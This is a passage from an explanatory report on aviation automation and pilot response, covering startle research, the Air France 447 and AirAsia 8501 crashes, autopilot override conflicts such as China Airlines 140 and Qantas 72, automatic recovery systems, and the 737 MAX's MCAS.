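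None of the eight events in Chen and colleagues' study was an autoflight failure. The closest were the false stall warning and the blank display, which gave wrong information or none. The pilots flew alone, while an airline pilot has a colleague who might spot a mistake or take over some of the work. Most of the study pilots' experience was on aircraft much larger than the one simulated. They also knew they were in a simulator, so they were probably less startled than they would be in a real emergency.

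Physiological measurements might reduce the dependence on questionnaires. In *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025) used them to try to tell startle from surprise, which is often hard in practice. In the stall experiment, heart rate rose equally whether or not the pilots expected the stall, which suggests that heart rate alone would not be enough.

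### Why laboratory results disagree

Some laboratory studies have found little harm from startle, and one found a benefit. In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) had 34 people, mostly students, do simple sums on a screen. Participants compared each answer with 50 in the easy version and with the answer from two sums earlier in the hard version. At unpredictable moments, they heard either a startling 95-decibel noise or a soft 65-decibel beep.

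Schwartz and colleagues divided accuracy by response time for the three sums after each sound. Overall, this score did not differ significantly between startling noises and beeps. In the hard version, people scored higher after a startling noise (*d* = 0.54). The researchers think the noises caused moderate stress, which made participants try harder. They add that each person heard six startling noises, and that the later ones may have lost their effect. About a third of the participants never showed a visible startle.

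In *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, Sehlström, Ljungberg and colleagues (2022) used an even simpler task. When a cross appeared in one of four squares, 38 participants pressed the matching key, and 12 of the 900 trials began with a burst of noise at 105 decibels. Their heart rates rose by about 15 beats per minute. Responses were not significantly slower than usual on the noise trials, but they were significantly slower, by about 20 milliseconds, on the trials immediately after. The difference between these two sets of trials was not significant, so the study is weak evidence that the slowing is delayed.

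A startling sound can even speed people up if they have already prepared a movement and are only waiting for a signal, because the sound can trigger the movement early. Pilots rarely benefit from this because they usually first have to decide what to do.

Estimates of how long the impairment lasts also vary. The *narrative review* gives 30 to 60 seconds. Sehlström and colleagues describe older experiments in which a startling noise disrupted visual tracking for two seconds when the task was very easy and five seconds when it was harder. In another experiment they describe, the effects on sorting shapes lasted up to 30 seconds.

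The demands of the task probably explain part of the disagreement. In the laboratory, the noise meant nothing, and people could return to what they had been doing. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, some events created new work. Responses slowed sharply after every failure and after the lightning, but they recovered quickly after the lightning and the blank display, neither of which required immediate correction. After the engine failure, the flap failure and the cargo shift, they stayed slow for all 28 seconds measured. The false stall warning had a similar effect although the aircraft was flying normally, possibly because the alarm kept sounding.

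The new work a surprise creates cannot fully explain its effect on pilots. Landman describes an experiment by Wayne Martin and colleagues in which pilots flew the same missed approach, abandoning the landing and climbing away, with and without an unexpected fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. A third of the pilots started the climb late when they heard the noises, even though the noises did not require a change of plan. Unlike a burst of noise during mental arithmetic, a fire alarm requires a pilot to consider whether the aircraft is on fire before carrying on.

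## When the autopilot disconnects and the pilot must fly by hand

When an autopilot switches itself off, an alarm sounds and one of the pilots must immediately fly by hand an aircraft in which something has just gone wrong. In cruise, the pilots may have been thinking about weather and fuel a second earlier. In the cases that investigators have studied in most detail, the automation disconnected as its designers intended.

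### Why an autopilot switches itself off

An autopilot needs reliable measurements, and its computers check them largely by comparing duplicates. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, explains how the Airbus A330 does this with airspeed. Three forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes measure the pressure of the oncoming air. For each probe, the aircraft calculates a speed from the difference between this pressure and that of the surrounding air. If one speed strays too far from the other two, the autoflight computers ignore it. If they reject two, the autopilot and autothrust disconnect and the flight director's command bars disappear.

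Comparing airspeed readings can fail if two probes freeze in the same way, because the two wrong readings agree and the correct one appears faulty.

The crew hear an alarm known as the "cavalry charge" and see a red message that the autopilot is off. Engine power stays at its last value until a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses a button on them. On the A330 in 2009, further messages listed other effects of the fault, but none identified disagreeing airspeed readings as the cause.

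The fly-by-wire computers interpret the pilot's stick movements using a set of rules called a control law. They also compare the speeds independently. If the speeds disagree too much, or the value they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch from normal law to a version of alternate law.

| | Normal law | Alternate 2 law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick forward or back sets | How sharply the flight path curves up or down | The same | The position of the control surfaces |
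| Stick left or right sets | The rate of roll | The position of the control surfaces | The position of the control surfaces |
| If the pilot keeps pulling back | The computers prevent a stall | The aircraft can stall, after a warning | The aircraft can stall, after a warning |

Frozen probes can disconnect the autopilot and autothrust and remove the protection against stalling within seconds. The margin for error is small, because at a typical cruising speed the stall warning sounds if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) increases by only about 1.5 degrees. The A330's displays did not show that angle.

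### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, near the equator. The captain had left to rest at about 02:02 UTC. The co-pilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was flying, and the co-pilot in the left seat, who had 6,547, was monitoring. They had just turned slightly left to avoid weather and reduced speed. BEA concluded that ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes.

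| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft did | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected, and the control law changed to alternate. The aircraft rolled 8 degrees right in two seconds. | The disconnection alarm, a collapse in displayed speed, a false loss of about 300 feet, and two very short stall warnings | The pilot flying took control and moved the stick left and back. |
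| 02:10:16 | The nose rose to 11 degrees, and the climb reached as much as 7,000 feet per minute. | A changing list of fault messages | The pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds" and read out messages in no clear order. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side, almost to its limits. |
| 02:10:36 | It was near 37,000 feet and still climbing. | The left speed display was correct again, at 223 knots. | The pilot monitoring had noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. |
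| 02:10:51 | It approached a stall at about 37,500 feet. | A continuous stall warning, then shaking. The command bars had returned and called for a climb. | The pilot flying set full power and pulled back. The pilot monitoring was calling the captain. |
| About 02:11:06 | It was close to its highest point, about 38,000 feet. | All three speeds agreed, at 185 knots. | The pilot flying kept pulling back. |
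| About 02:11:45 | It was falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. | The speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped. | The captain had just returned. The pilot flying held the stick back and fully left for about 30 seconds. |
| After 02:12:17 | The angle of attack decreased but stayed above 35 degrees. | The speeds returned and the stall warning started again. | The pilot flying had pushed the nose down. |
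| 02:14:28 | It hit the sea. | Ground proximity warnings for the last 11 seconds | Both pilots had moved their sticks at once about 40 seconds earlier. |

Everyone on board died, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The pilot's first pull on the stick is fairly easy to understand. The aircraft corrects its altitude reading for speed, so when the speed reading falsely dropped, the altitude reading fell too, and he may have been trying to regain the height. BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept the nose up. In a simulation of about the first 50 seconds without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

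The climb used up the speed that was keeping the aircraft away from a stall. If thrust and drag roughly cancel, speed (*v*) and height (*h*) are related by the conservation of energy:

½v₁² + gh₁ = ½v₂² + gh₂

An A330 flying at 35,000 feet with a true airspeed of 461 knots slows to about 380 knots if it climbs 3,000 feet. The displayed airspeed, which also reads lower in thinner air, would drop by roughly 65 knots, from 272 to about 206. The stall warning would normally begin about 40 knots below cruising speed.

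The stall warning stopped because of a rule meant to prevent false alarms. The sensors that measure angle of attack are unreliable in very slow airflow, so the computers treat their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. In the stall, air reached the speed probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds fell below this limit. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning returned, then stopped when he raised the nose again. At least twice, he seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling back.

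The artificial horizon was little help in recognising the stall. At the last recorded moment, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, which normally means a climb. But the aircraft was descending at 10,900 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, and moving forward over the ground at 107 knots, so it was falling at an angle of about 45 degrees.

### Flying without an airspeed reading

Pilots memorize a procedure for unreliable airspeed. They disconnect the autopilot, autothrust and flight director, then set the nose angle and engine power to prescribed values. In cruise, this meant 5 degrees nose-up and climb power. Once the aircraft is stable, they look up more exact values for level flight in a table.

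Neither setting depends on the Pitot probes. The artificial horizon uses motion sensors inside the aircraft, and the power display uses measurements from the engines. In steady flight with the wings level, the settings also determine the airspeed:

pitch = angle of climb + angle of attack

lift ≈ weight

thrust − drag = weight × sin(angle of climb)

Lift and drag depend on airspeed and angle of attack. At a known weight and altitude, once the pilot has fixed the pitch and thrust, three equations determine the three remaining unknowns, which are airspeed, angle of attack and angle of climb. The manufacturer can therefore calculate the resulting speeds in advance. An aircraft that is too slow for its settings sinks, and gravity helps it gain speed, while one that is too fast climbs and slows down.

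The procedure works only if the aircraft is still flying normally, because holding the nose up does not produce a climb once the wings have stalled. The memorised values are also only temporary. Flight 447 had been cruising with its nose up about 2.5 degrees, so raising it to 5 degrees would have started a gentle climb. The power setting mattered too. The autothrust had been slowing the aircraft when it disconnected, and it left the engines at 84% on the scale pilots use for power, when level flight required 95%.

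The crew of flight 447 recognised within about ten seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Air France reserved the procedure's memorised steps for cases where the problem "dangerously affected" the flight, and its pilots practised them at low altitude, where the obvious danger is hitting the ground. The two co-pilots had done the exercise in a simulator within the previous six months. In that scenario the airspeed readings disagreed without setting off any fault messages, while on flight 447 fault messages filled the screen.

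### Crews who kept control

The BEA examined 13 other cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents, including one of 3,500 feet.

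These crews were not noticeably better at diagnosis than flight 447's. Four of the 13 did not recognise that their airspeed was unreliable, and the recordings and interviews contain no sign that any crew applied the memory procedure. Their failures were not all easier, either. The longest continuous loss of valid speed was three minutes and 20 seconds, whereas flight 447's displays agreed again after about a minute.

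The difference was the flight path. The pilots generally kept the nose near its cruising position or descended, which preserved their speed while they worked out what had happened. This had roughly the effect the procedure is meant to have. They may have been partly lucky, since several left the engines at a fixed power for more than a minute, which would have been dangerous at low power.

A TAM flight in November 2003 began more like flight 447. After at least two probes iced up at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose by 8 degrees and the stall warning sounded, so they pushed the nose down hard. They repeated this pattern for four minutes, as the forces on the aircraft ranged from almost twice normal gravity to slightly less than zero, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The TAM crew were apparently as startled as the Air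 France pilots and handled the controls no more gently, but they survived because they lowered the nose when the stall warning sounded.

BEA had enough data for only these 13 cases, so they cannot show how often crews manage such a failure well. In these cases, crews did not need to diagnose the failure correctly to keep control.

### Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 was flying from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people on board when its autopilot disconnected after a pilot tried to clear a minor fault. A cracked solder joint was causing faults in the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move. DW reported that the limiter had malfunctioned 23 times in the previous year. *Broken component, pilot error led AirAsia crash* (The Jakarta Post, 2015) lists the fault warning at 06:01, 06:09, 06:13 and 06:15.

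After the fourth warning on AirAsia Flight 8501, someone reset a circuit breaker, which interrupted power to one of the two flight augmentation computers that manage the rudder, according to AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015). Aviation Today's *AirAsia Flight 8501 Crash Caused by Pilot Error, Rudder Units* (2015) quotes official findings of a fault in one computer and then in both. The autopilot and autothrust disengaged, and the flight controls changed to alternate law.

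The reset was deliberate. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), by Indonesia's transport investigators, places the breaker for one of the computers behind the first officer's seat, and The Christian Science Monitor's *AirAsia crash investigation* noted that the captain would have had to leave his seat to reach it. He may have been copying an earlier repair. Three days before, he had reported the same fault on the same aircraft during pushback, and maintenance staff had reset both computers by pulling their breakers, according to AeroInside's *Indonesia Asia A320 over Java Sea on Dec 28th 2014*. Because the aircraft was on the ground, nobody had to fly it by hand after that reset.

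On AirAsia QZ8501, the first officer, with 2,247 flying hours, was flying, and the captain, with 20,537, was monitoring. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that nine seconds passed before anyone flew manually, that the pilots apparently miscommunicated, and that the aircraft climbed rapidly. It then entered a stall that the investigators believed the crew could not recover from, and everyone on board died.

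This accident helps test explanations of flight 447. The power interruption did not block any airspeed probes, and the stall warning continued until the recording ended. A crew can therefore stall an aircraft after a sudden handover and fail to recover even without false airspeed readings or a stall warning that stops when the pilot pulls back.

### Was it a failure to fly by hand?

The co-pilots of flight 447 flew poorly by hand in the first ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but a lack of hand-flying skill does not explain the next minute well. The BEA calls their early inputs abrupt and excessive. They had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, and their stall exercises in the simulator had been at about 10,000 feet, with a warning they expected. Surprise probably made their response worse, as it did for the airline pilots in Landman's stall experiment.

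By 02:10:49, the pilot flying had the roll under control and had brought the nose back down to a little above 6 degrees. He then raised it again and kept pulling back through most of a 54-second stall warning. He seems to have been aiming for the wrong attitude rather than missing the right one through poor technique, although BEA could not establish what his aim was.

The pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. A message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots are taught to fear overspeed at high altitude. Shortly before the continuous stall warning, he reduced power. Some 50 seconds after it began, he said, "I have the impression we have speed," moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Yet he had set full power when the warning started, which is closer to a stall response. He may also have held the common belief that this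 aircraft could not stall, which was true only in normal law. The evidence fits a pilot who had no settled diagnosis better than one who was consistently wrong. But the lack of a diagnosis is not a sufficient explanation, because four of the 13 other crews also failed to identify the problem.

The warnings made the problem harder to diagnose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The first stall warnings were so short that the pilot monitoring asked, "What is that?" Other crews had also tended to dismiss such warnings, and BEA thought another crew could well have ignored these. The returning command bars were probably more harmful, because they indicated a climb as the aircraft approached the stall. The on-and-off stall warning that has since attracted much attention cannot explain how the aircraft stalled, because it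 began only after the 54 seconds of continuous warning, by which time BEA thought recovery was doubtful.

Poor coordination removed the best chance of correcting the mistake. The two sticks do not move together, so the pilot monitoring could not easily see or feel that his colleague was pulling back. He noticed the climb about 20 seconds before the continuous stall warning and told the pilot flying to descend. But he gave no pitch angle to aim for, and when the nose began to come down he went back to looking for the fault. At 02:11:37 he took control without saying that he was keeping it, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without a word. The captain had left without saying in front of both co-pilots which of them was in charge. When he returned, they told him they had lost control and had tried everything, but neither mentioned that the aircraft had just climbed 3,000 feet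 with its nose held up.

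## Overriding automation that is doing the wrong thing

Flights 447 and 8501 crashed after the automation had stopped flying the aircraft. In other cases the automation stayed engaged and worked against the pilots, who had four ways to stop it. All the automation in these events was explicitly programmed rather than trained on data.

| What the pilot does | What the system does next | How the pilot can tell |
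|---|---|---|
| Disconnects it, usually with a button on the control column or stick | It stops giving commands, but the aircraft keeps its last trim setting. Other systems, such as the autothrottle, may stay on. | An alarm sounds and the autopilot's label changes or disappears. |
| Overpowers it by force on the controls | Depending on its design and mode, it either disconnects or stays engaged and works against the pilot. | If it disconnects, the alarm sounds. If it doesn't, the main clue is how hard the pilot has to push. |
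| Selects another mode | It stays engaged and follows a different target, unless its logic rules out the change. | The mode label changes. |
| Removes its power or data, for example with a circuit breaker | It shuts down or uses another source. Systems that depend on it may shut down too. | Fault messages appear, but they may not list everything the crew has lost. |

The breaker reset on flight 8501 shows the drawback of removing power, since an attempt to clear a minor fault also disconnected the autopilot. Applying force to the controls is more instinctive, but its effect is harder to predict because the same push can have opposite results in different modes.

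### The pilot pushes and the autopilot trims

Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower an airliner's nose. The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the back, and on most airliners the whole surface can tilt. The elevator is the hinged section along its rear edge, which moves with the control column. To trim the aircraft, a pilot or the autopilot tilts the stabilizer until the aircraft holds its attitude with no force on the column. On the Airbus A300, the stabilizer has about three times the elevator's area, so a badly set stabilizer can overcome any column input from the pilot.

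In the early 1990s, the A300's autopilot disconnected in most modes if a pilot pushed or pulled the column with a force of more than 15 kilograms, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus 300B4-622R*. It stayed engaged in the landing and go-around modes (a go-around is abandoning a landing and climbing away). In those modes, pushing the column moved the elevator, but the autopilot tilted the stabilizer the opposite way to regain its target. The operating manual warned that "a risk of out of trim is real".

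An A310, a shorter version of the A300, got into this state on 11 February 1991. The East German airline Interflug was flying it to Moscow with 109 people on board, and a controller told the crew to go around during the approach. They selected go-around mode at about 1,275 feet. The captain thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed the column forward. The autopilot responded with nose-up trim until the stabilizer was at 12 degrees nose-up and the elevator at 14 degrees nose-down.

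As the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot switched to altitude capture, a mode in which force on the column did disconnect it. The captain was still pushing, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the stabilizer in an extreme nose-up position. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft stalled at about 4,300 feet. It dived to about 1,400 feet, then climbed and stalled again. On the fourth climb it reached 11,755 feet.

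Like the 737 crew near Brisbane that Landman describes, the crew thought the autopilot was still engaged. They recovered after reducing power and operating the electric trim switch, apparently without meaning to, and nobody was hurt.

### China Airlines flight 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. The timeline combines the FAA's account with the official Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

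| Time (UTC) | Altitude | What the crew did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | 1,070 ft | The first officer accidentally triggered the GO lever, which selects go-around mode. | Power increased and the aircraft levelled off above the approach path. |
| 11:14:18 | 1,040 ft | The first officer engaged both autopilots and kept pushing the column forward. | The autopilots also entered go-around mode. Within 18 seconds, the stabilizer moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. |
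| About 11:14:48 | 700 ft | The first officer was still pushing. | The autopilots were now off, but the stabilizer stayed at 12.3 degrees. As the speed fell, a protection against stalling increased the power. |
| 11:15:02 | 510 ft | The captain took over, pushed the column nearly to its limit and soon reduced power. | The nose kept rising. |
| 11:15:11 | – | The captain decided to go around. | Power increased again and the aircraft climbed steeply. |
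| 11:15:31 | 1,730 ft | – | After pitching up to about 53 degrees, the aircraft stalled and its nose dropped. |
| 11:15:45 | Ground | – | It crashed beside the runway. |

Of the 271 people on board, 264 died. The captain could not hold the nose down because of an imbalance between three turning effects, or moments:

engine moment + stabilizer moment > greatest opposing elevator moment

The engines hang below the wings, so extra power pushes the nose up. The moments from the stabilizer and elevator shrink with the square of the airspeed, but the moment from the engines doesn't shrink in the same way, so each increase in power became harder to counter as the aircraft slowed. The automatic protection and the captain's go-around both added power, which is a reasonable response to low speed when an aircraft is in trim.

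The crew had tried most of the available remedies. The captain saw that the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the first officer to disengage it. But selecting land mode did not cancel go-around mode, and the crew had to select a different mode. The first officer tried to relieve the force on the column with the electric trim switches, but they had no effect while an autopilot was engaged. By the time the autopilots were off, the stabilizer was almost at its limit, and disconnecting them did not move it back.

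The cockpit gave few signs of the problem. A trim wheel beside the thrust levers turned with the stabilizer, but pilots looking ahead could not see it, and its markings would have been hard to read in the dark. A warning sounded when a pilot moved the stabilizer with the electric switches, but not when the autopilot moved it.

The Japanese investigators concentrated on the crew's errors. According to the FAA, they believed that a crew who understood the system would have disconnected the autopilot and avoided the accident. They were probably right, but this doesn't explain why pushing the column seemed sensible. According to the encyclopedia article *China Airlines Flight 140*, the captain had spent most of his career on the Boeing 747, where pushing the column overrode the autopilot. Pushing also worked in most modes on the A300. Like the MD-88 captain and the pilot of Asiana flight 214,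 he seems to have relied on a rule that had an exception.

### A fix that was only recommended

Airbus already knew about the problem. On an approach to Helsinki in 1989, an A300 captain accidentally triggered the GO levers at about 860 feet and pushed against the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots before he recovered it by turning the trim wheel by hand. The FAA describes a similar conflict on an A300 in 1985.

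In June 1993, Airbus offered airlines a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair, so the aircraft that crashed at Nagoya did not have it.

France required a modification in August 1994. In November, the FAA required airlines to add a warning to the flight manual within ten days and to modify the computers within 60 days so that the autopilot would also disconnect in land and go-around modes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had asked for a disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, and for an alert whenever the stabilizer moved from any cause.

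If every push on the column disconnected the autopilot, a pilot who knocked it during an automatic landing in fog would suddenly have to fly by hand a few feet above a runway he could not see. This risk may be why Airbus originally exempted the landing and go-around modes, and why its first modification worked only above 400 feet.

The current American certification rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires a quick-disconnect control for each pilot and a distinct warning when the autopilot disconnects. It also covers the Nagoya problem, because the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew apply an override force. In its guidance, the FAA favours an autopilot that disconnects under a significant force, but a manufacturer may use another design if it shows that it is safe.

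The FAA gives an example involving a Boeing autothrottle. In September 1993, an Air France 747 was approaching Tahiti when its automation began a go-around by itself. The pilot held the thrust levers back and continued the landing. One lever slipped from his grip and moved to full power. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon, and four people had minor injuries. Disconnecting the autothrottle would have removed the need to hold the levers.

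### When the autopilot button makes no difference

Fly-by-wire computers keep working after the autopilot disconnects, and Qantas flight 72 showed what can happen when they use false data. The account below comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain took over. About two minutes later, the nose pitched down sharply. He pulled back on the stick, at first with no apparent effect. The aircraft lost 650 feet, then another 400 in a smaller pitch-down a few minutes later. The pitch-downs injured 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

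The computers had a check that should have rejected the false data. When one measurement of the angle of attack suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if another false spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, it could pass the check. The envelope protection then responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and lowered the nose.

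The autopilot was already off, so disconnecting it was not an option. The captain could not override the computers with his stick, because it only sent them inputs. The remaining option was to remove the bad data by switching off the faulty unit, and Airbus later gave crews a procedure for this. The procedure depends on the pilots identifying the right unit, which is hard when false stall and overspeed warnings are sounding together.

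In October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air over the Gulf of Mexico when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators (BEA), says the pitch-down probably occurred as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The ELACs belong to the fly-by-wire system, not the autopilot. A pilot who blamed the autopilot and disconnected it would have removed the system that was correcting the pitch-down. JetBlue identified the second of the two computers as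 faulty and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) traced the vulnerability to one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. European and American regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight.

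The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 family, according to TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw*. On most of them, engineers only had to reload the previous software, which Airbus first estimated would take three hours per aircraft. Some older aircraft needed new computers. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss* reports that the withdrawn version was meant to help prevent loss of control. As with Rushby's repairs to the MD-88 autopilot, a change made to remove one hazard may have introduced another.

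The link between radiation and the JetBlue incident remains unproven. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a message to other safety specialists, Ladkin (2025) noted that the European order referred to replacing or modifying a computer, not just reloading its software. He suggested that the newer hardware might be more sensitive to radiation, or that the newer software might contain an action that corrupted data could trigger.

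Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer point out that the French notice mentions a switchover, not radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two explanations are compatible, because the notice does not give a cause for the switchover. In April 2026, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Even so, the recall was reasonable, because it took only a few hours' work per aircraft and removed a possible cause of structural failure.

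### Airbus, Boeing and the final say

Airbus and Boeing both let pilots disconnect the autopilot with a button. They differ mainly in how their aircraft respond when a pilot flying by hand tries to exceed the limits the designers consider safe. An Airbus in normal law has hard limits, so the computers prevent it from banking beyond about 67 degrees or exceeding a set angle of attack, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 and 787 have soft limits, which make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches them but which a pilot can exceed by applying enough force. The 777 also has a switch that disconnects its main flight computers and gives the pilot more direct control.

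Hard limits are most useful when a pilot has only seconds to avoid a mountain. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without having to judge how close it is to stalling, which a startled pilot is unlikely to do well. Airbus reports a large fall in loss-of-control accidents, which is consistent with this argument, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of hard limits.

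Boeing lets pilots override the automation's limits because the designers may not have foreseen the emergency, or the data may be wrong. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power. The crew pulled out of the dive at around five times normal gravity, twice the load the aircraft was designed for. This damaged the aircraft but saved everyone on board. A hard limit would have allowed only a gentler pull. An Airbus engineer could reply that envelope protection might have prevented the dive.

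Qantas 72 supports Boeing's side more directly, because the protection itself caused the upset. Flight 447 shows that hard limits also have another weakness, because pilots can come to depend on a protection that disappears when the sensors fail. These cases do not settle which approach saves more lives, since nobody can count the stalls that protection prevented. Neither company applies its philosophy to every function. The thrust levers on the Tahiti 747 moved against the pilot, and a function on the 737 MAX repeatedly moved the stabilizer against the pilot.

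The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argues that pilots must be able to instantly override or disengage any automated system that affects the flight path, and must keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. It also calls for clear indications, intuitive controls and thorough training. The Nagoya crash supports the case for clear indications at least as strongly as the case for instant override, because the crew had a disconnect button but did not know what the autopilot was doing to the trim.

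The demand is harder to apply to envelope protection. A single off switch might have helped the captain of Qantas 72, but a pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is flying too fast could use the same switch to remove the protection he needs.

### Systems that take control from the pilot

Some systems are designed to act when a pilot has lost consciousness and cannot override anything. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on the F-16 fighter in 2014, compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the path is safe.

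The American military credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one especially convincing case in 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a dive. He probably would not have survived otherwise. A count of saves leaves out the times the system acted unnecessarily or failed to act, so it does not measure the overall benefit.

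Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. The designers therefore made the system wait until almost the last moment to pull up, and gave the pilot a way to override it. Waiting reduces mistaken activations but leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. Satellite interference, which causes false terrain warnings in airliners, could mislead both the system and a pilot deciding whether to override it.

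Garmin's Autoland can take over the rest of a flight in a small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot appears incapacitated. It chooses an airport, broadcasts the plan by radio, lands and stops the engines. Pressing an autopilot disconnect button cancels it.

Autoland's first reported emergency use was on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and Autoland engaged automatically, according to the operator's statement in The Air Current. Autoland landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

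The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The landing shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency flight, but it probably should not count as two lives saved, because the operator said that both pilots remained capable throughout. Letting the system fly was still a sensible precaution, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, and a mask may not fit or work properly.

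The automatic radio calls nevertheless reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle News' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real-World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The mistake did no apparent harm here, since controllers would want to keep other traffic away in either case. At a busy airport, an unnecessary activation could force other aircraft to break off their approaches. It could also confuse controllers if the pilots then took over and chose a different runway.

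Mistakenly cancelling a landing could be worse. The disconnect button lets a healthy pilot stop an unnecessary landing, as IFALPA would want, but a pilot who is short of oxygen and feels fine could also use it to cancel a landing that is needed.

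## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed speed of pilot response

A manufacturer that relies on pilots to stop a malfunctioning system has to assume how quickly they will recognise the problem. When Boeing assessed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX, it assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

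### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabilizer nose-down. According to the Indonesian investigators, KNKT, it was added because certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and because the MAX had to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

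MCAS was programmed automation, and its original rules were fairly simple:

1. Start if a pilot is flying by hand, the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) are fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack is above a threshold.
2. Tilt the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depends on the angle of attack and the speed.
3. When the angle falls far enough, move the stabilizer back.
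4. Stop if a pilot uses the electric trim switches, but start again if the angle is still too high five seconds after the pilot finishes.

The aircraft had two flight control computers and an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose could not bring the reading below the MCAS threshold, so MCAS would start again after every correction the pilot made.

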